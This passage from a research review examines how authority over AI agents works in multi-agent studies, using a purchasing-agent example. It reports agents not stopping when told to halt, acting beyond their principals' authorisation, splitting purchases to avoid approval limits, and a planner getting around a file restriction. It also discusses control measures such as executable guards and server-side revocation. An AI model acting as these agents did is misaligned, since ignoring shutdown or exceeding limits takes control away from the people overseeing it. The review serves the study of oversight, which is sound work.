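An agent with authority over another can also spoil its good work. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026), one model chose among seven options and a second call to the same model reviewed the choice. Ali applied two rules of authority to the same review. Under the broad rule, the reviewer's recommendation always replaced the original choice. Under the narrow rule, it did so only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke a binding constraint and that the replacement did not.

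In one set of 96 tasks where the original choice was correct, reviewers under the broad rule replaced it with a worse one 85 times with each of the two models tested. Reviewers under the narrow rule never did this, and they were just as good at correcting choices that broke the constraint. But the narrow rule also blocks useful improvements. In a second set of tasks, where the original choice was allowed but not the best, reviewers with broad authority found the best option more often than those with narrow authority, by 51 percentage points with one model and 87.5 with the other.

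Both models were small, and the tasks were artificial. Still, Ali directly addresses authority over another agent's decisions. O could have the power to cancel P's order if O can show that the order breaks one of Alpha's rules. If O only thinks that another supplier would be better, it could advise P and leave the decision to P.

### Where prompts were enough

Prompts worked in POLIS and in the software teams but failed in the market. The studies used different models and tasks, so any explanation is partly a guess, but differences between the prompts may be part of the reason. The detailed POLIS prompt named the prohibited act, addressed the obvious excuses, and pointed to other ways of completing the task. The safety lead's instructions likewise gave one agent a definite job. The market constitution prohibited a pattern that develops over many rounds, but also told each firm to choose the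 quantities that maximised its own profit. An agent running a firm could believe it was following that instruction when it concentrated on the firm's cheaper product.

P's limit includes both kinds of rule. "Ask before placing an order above 1,000 euros" is like the POLIS rule, and a good prompt will probably get P to comply nearly all the time. "Don't split purchases to avoid asking" concerns a pattern across several orders, and each small order can have an innocent explanation. For this second rule, Alpha would do better to add up P's recent orders and require approval when the total gets too high.

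Real instructions are also often vaguer than the ones in these experiments. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) is a benchmark based on real incidents in which agents went beyond what their principals had asked. In one case, the agent posted a reply through its principal's account without authorisation.

The case for executable rules is strongest when somebody withdraws an agent's autonomy in the middle of a task. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) measured what running agents do when they receive a signal to halt. Two OpenAI models did not stop in any of 40 runs, even when they had clearly noticed the signal, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. Software that ended the run when the signal appeared stopped all 120 runs across six models, but agents that had to stop by themselves on the same task did so only 23% of the time. M's revocation should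 therefore go to the server that executes P's orders, and a message to P can follow but is optional.

### Did the agents contest who sets their limits?

One of Chen's five rules gave agents some say by letting them vote on whom to remove. GPT-5.1 did worse under this rule than under any other, losing 76% of its agents on average. The agents tended to hold back their contributions and campaign against each other. They could not change the rule itself, which required them to remove someone by vote.

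*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) gives agents much more power over their rules. Five agents fish in a shared lake. In each round they can propose laws written as short Python programs. Other software tests each program before the agents vote on it. A law that wins a majority stays in force and can cap catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or expel a member.

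These fishing agents limited their own autonomy by imposing caps on their catches. Caps made up almost half of all proposals, and about 35% of them passed. With plenty of fish, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% to 75% when agents could make laws, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the lake could not feed all five agents, lawmaking barely helped. The fishing agents had a reason to accept limits because, unlike Alpha's purchasing agents, they suffered from their own excesses.

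They were much less willing to expel anyone, and the outcome depended heavily on what the ballot showed. Rehm put the same expulsion law to voters in two versions. When the law took effect at once and the preview named the agent who would be expelled, 8% of votes were in favour. When it took effect in a later round, so the preview showed no effects, 55% were. Printing the full program on the ballot did not eliminate the difference. M could make the same mistake with a form that raises P's limit "if stock runs low", because a preview based on today's settings would show no change. The form should list what each condition would do to the limit.

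In a variant of the game, the researcher let one agent enact laws without a vote. The other agents could not remove that agent from office or amend the voting procedure. In terms of Artikis's levels, Rehm's agents could change the rules of level 0 but had no level 1.

| Study | Closest thing to a change of autonomy | Who could make it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abdullah X | A file's permission becomes "allowed" | The planner, with or without authority |
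| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | A firm's suspension and return | The Controller, under fixed rules |
| Marsden and colleagues | None | Nobody |
| Chen | An agent's removal | A fixed rule, or the agents by vote |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | A coder's authority over every file | The manager, on the researchers' instructions |
| Ali | A reviewer's power to replace a decision | The researcher |
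| Rehm | Catch limits and expulsion | The agents, by majority vote |

Agents could not challenge the authority that set their limits in any of these experiments. A planner in POLIS could get around a restriction, and agents in the lake experiment could argue over what the limits should be, but the question of who was entitled to decide never came up. Outsiders did take control of agents in *Agents of Chaos*, but the study had no comparison group to show which safeguards would have prevented this.

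POLIS would be a good starting point for a direct test. P's spending limit would replace the file's permission, and live models would play P, O and B. B would profit from larger orders, and M would revoke O's power halfway through. Researchers could compare a prompt, a guard that reads the stored limit and a guard that checks who changed it. They would count the unauthorised increases that took effect and the legitimate reductions that P or O delayed. Some versions should give P an official way to object to M's decision, to see whether P still tries unofficial ways.
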